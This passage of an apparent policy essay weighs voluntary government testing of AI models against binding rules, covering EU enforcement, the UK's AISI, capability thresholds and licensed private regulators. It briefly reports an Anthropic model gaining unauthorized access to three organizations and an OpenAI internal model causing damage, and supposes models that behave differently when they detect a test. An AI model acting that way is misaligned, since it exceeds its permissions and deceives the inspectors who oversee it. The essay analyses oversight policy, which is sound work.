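Voluntary testing is hard to defend as both effective and harmless to small companies. If buyers avoid models that the government hasn't reviewed, the testing influences developers, but small companies have to take part whether they want to or not. Small companies have little to fear if buyers ignore the reviews, but then the reviews have little influence through the market. Thierer's objection therefore becomes stronger the more a voluntary program affects sales.

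He is right about the secrecy. A company can read a statute, and it can usually comment on a draft regulation and challenge a decision in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, also objected that only technology companies know what is in the August framework. Publishing most of the framework would satisfy part of both complaints, and the government could still keep the test questions secret.

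It doesn't follow that the government should do less testing. A free public test would help a small company far more than a large one. If a private safety test costs $2 million, that is 10 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 million, but only 0.004 percent for one that earns $50 billion.

The framework seems to leave out models that anyone can download, including the Chinese models that most concern Washington. Some small companies that release their models' weights fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. A binding American rule wouldn't entirely solve the problem of the Chinese models, since it couldn't easily stop people from downloading them abroad.

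### Brussels and London

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the European Commission had begun using the powers over general-purpose models that it gained in August. The EU's AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concern the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three other organizations.

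By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

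So far, the European case shows that voluntary disclosure gave a regulator less than it wanted, and that the regulator could formally ask for more. It doesn't show that enforcement prevents accidents, because the powers took effect after the break-in. Enforcement also wasn't fast. OpenAI had announced changes to its security by August 26, while the Commission still hadn't opened a formal investigation more than three months later. If the research exemption applies, the EU's enforceable rules won't cover the most alarming incident of the year.

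Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on principles before Parliament considers a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. AISI still relies on voluntary access, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

There is a reasonable case for Burnham's choice. Most of the companies AISI tests are American, and a British law could control what they sell in Britain much more easily than how they train a model in California. An international agreement could reach further, but it would need American support to have much effect, and Trump has promised not to limit AI development. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump played down further cooperation, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" Without American support,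 British ministers could spend years negotiating principles that bind nobody.

Comparing Britain with the EU can't isolate the effect of binding rules, because the same companies sell models in both places. If OpenAI improves its security to satisfy the Commission, people in Britain will be safer too, and the voluntary British approach will appear to have worked. The EU, in turn, can learn from AISI's published tests without paying for them.

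### Does testing lead to rules or delay them?

The United States appears to have delayed binding rules. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, Congress hadn't passed a general law on advanced AI, and the companies signed another voluntary pact. The new pact suggests that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

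But Congress might have failed to pass binding rules even without voluntary testing. House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed the lack of legislation on an "elusive" consensus as well as advances in technology, and many bills on other subjects also fail for lack of consensus. While voluntary testing continued, the EU passed its AI Act, and California and Illinois passed laws for the largest developers. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is sponsoring the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put federal oversight of advanced models under civilian leadership.

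The views of Whittlestone and Clark, who proposed public measurement in 2021, also suggest that testing and rules can go together. By 2023 Whittlestone was arguing for ways to enforce safety standards, and Clark wants governments to require companies to pay for licensed regulation.

A testing program probably makes it easier for politicians to postpone a decision, since they can say that experts are studying the matter. But it also makes a later law easier to write. A legislature that has already decided which test results would require action will find it much harder to keep asking for more studies.

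### Can rules keep pace?

Speaker Johnson said the proposals in an earlier report by a House AI task force had been "rendered obsolete". That supports the case for measurement first, at least for laws with detailed technical requirements. A statute that named a particular benchmark would become outdated. A requirement that developers contain their agents would last longer, but an agency would have to keep updating what counts as adequate containment.

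Regulators already do this for simpler systems. Rost reports that by early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, most of them narrow systems. A manufacturer can agree with the agency in advance on how a device may change after it goes on sale, and then doesn't need a new authorization for every planned update. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong, partly because it can recall a device. But none of the authorized devices used generative AI, so the agency's record is little evidence of how well it would regulate much more capable general models.

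Rost also compared five other ways of governing AI and found that developers' voluntary commitments had the weakest design. These are one person's ratings, and they can't show whether oversight is poor because the institutions are weak or because advanced models are hard to understand. If the models are the main problem, enforcement powers won't be enough, because a model that behaves differently when it detects a test could mislead inspectors with a legal right of access as easily as those the developer invited.

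### Standards first, duties later

Anderljung and colleagues propose combining standards, reporting and enforcement. Experts would first develop standards for assessing and releasing models. Developers would tell a regulator about their most advanced work so that it knew which models to examine. The regulator would then enforce the standards through penalties or licenses.

This sequence gives advocates of measurement first much of what they want, but it can stall, as the EU's late standards for high-risk AI showed. A legislature could reduce that risk by setting a date for the duties to take effect and naming a fallback. For example, if no containment standard had been agreed by that date, developers would have to follow the latest version of the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Companies would then gain less from a slow standards committee. The fallback might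 be crude, but the committee could replace it by finishing its own standard.

### Rules above a measured capability

A law could also apply only to models that reach a certain level of ability. This would exempt most small developers, which meets part of Thierer's objection. The difficult part is deciding where to set that level and which models have reached it.

Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law. They suggest starting with models trained using a very large amount of computing power, which is easy to measure before anyone tests the model. But better data and methods can produce a very capable model with less computing power, so Anderljung and colleagues expect regulators to refine the definition over time.

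A direct test of ability is more relevant but less certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that duties begin when a model can solve 50 percent of a certain class of hacking task, and the tester has 200 of them. A model whose true success rate is 53 percent would score below 50 percent about 18 percent of the time. A cautious regulator could instead exempt a model only if the whole margin of error around its score is below 50 percent, which would require a score of 43 percent or less. The same model would then escape the duties less than 1 percent of the time, but a model with a true rate of 40 percent would wrongly face them about 17 percent of the time.

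More tasks would reduce both kinds of mistake, so spending on tests would make such a law fairer to developers and safer for the public. Developers would still have an incentive to get a low score, for instance by giving the model poor tools, so the regulator would have to run the test itself or supervise it closely. The regulator also could not wait for a model's release to test it, because OpenAI's internal model did its damage without being released.

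### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark want governments to create a market for regulation. The government would choose an outcome, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieved it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

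California's verification organizations do related work, but under Hadfield and Clark's plan a company couldn't opt out. Elected governments would also make the value judgments that the two think private standards bodies shouldn't make alone, such as how much risk to accept for faster innovation. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the companies buying regulation, but he and Hadfield proposed the plan in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

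The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the regulators against outcomes it had set. That could work well for bank fraud, where there are enough cases each year to see which regulator does better, but catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison. Suppose the government will accept one catastrophe a century among the companies that each regulator oversees. A regulator that met this target would have a 95 percent chance of no catastrophes over five years, but one that allowed five times as many would still have a 78 percent chance. The government would have to judge both regulators largely by testing the models they had approved, so it would need good tests of its own before it licensed any regulators.
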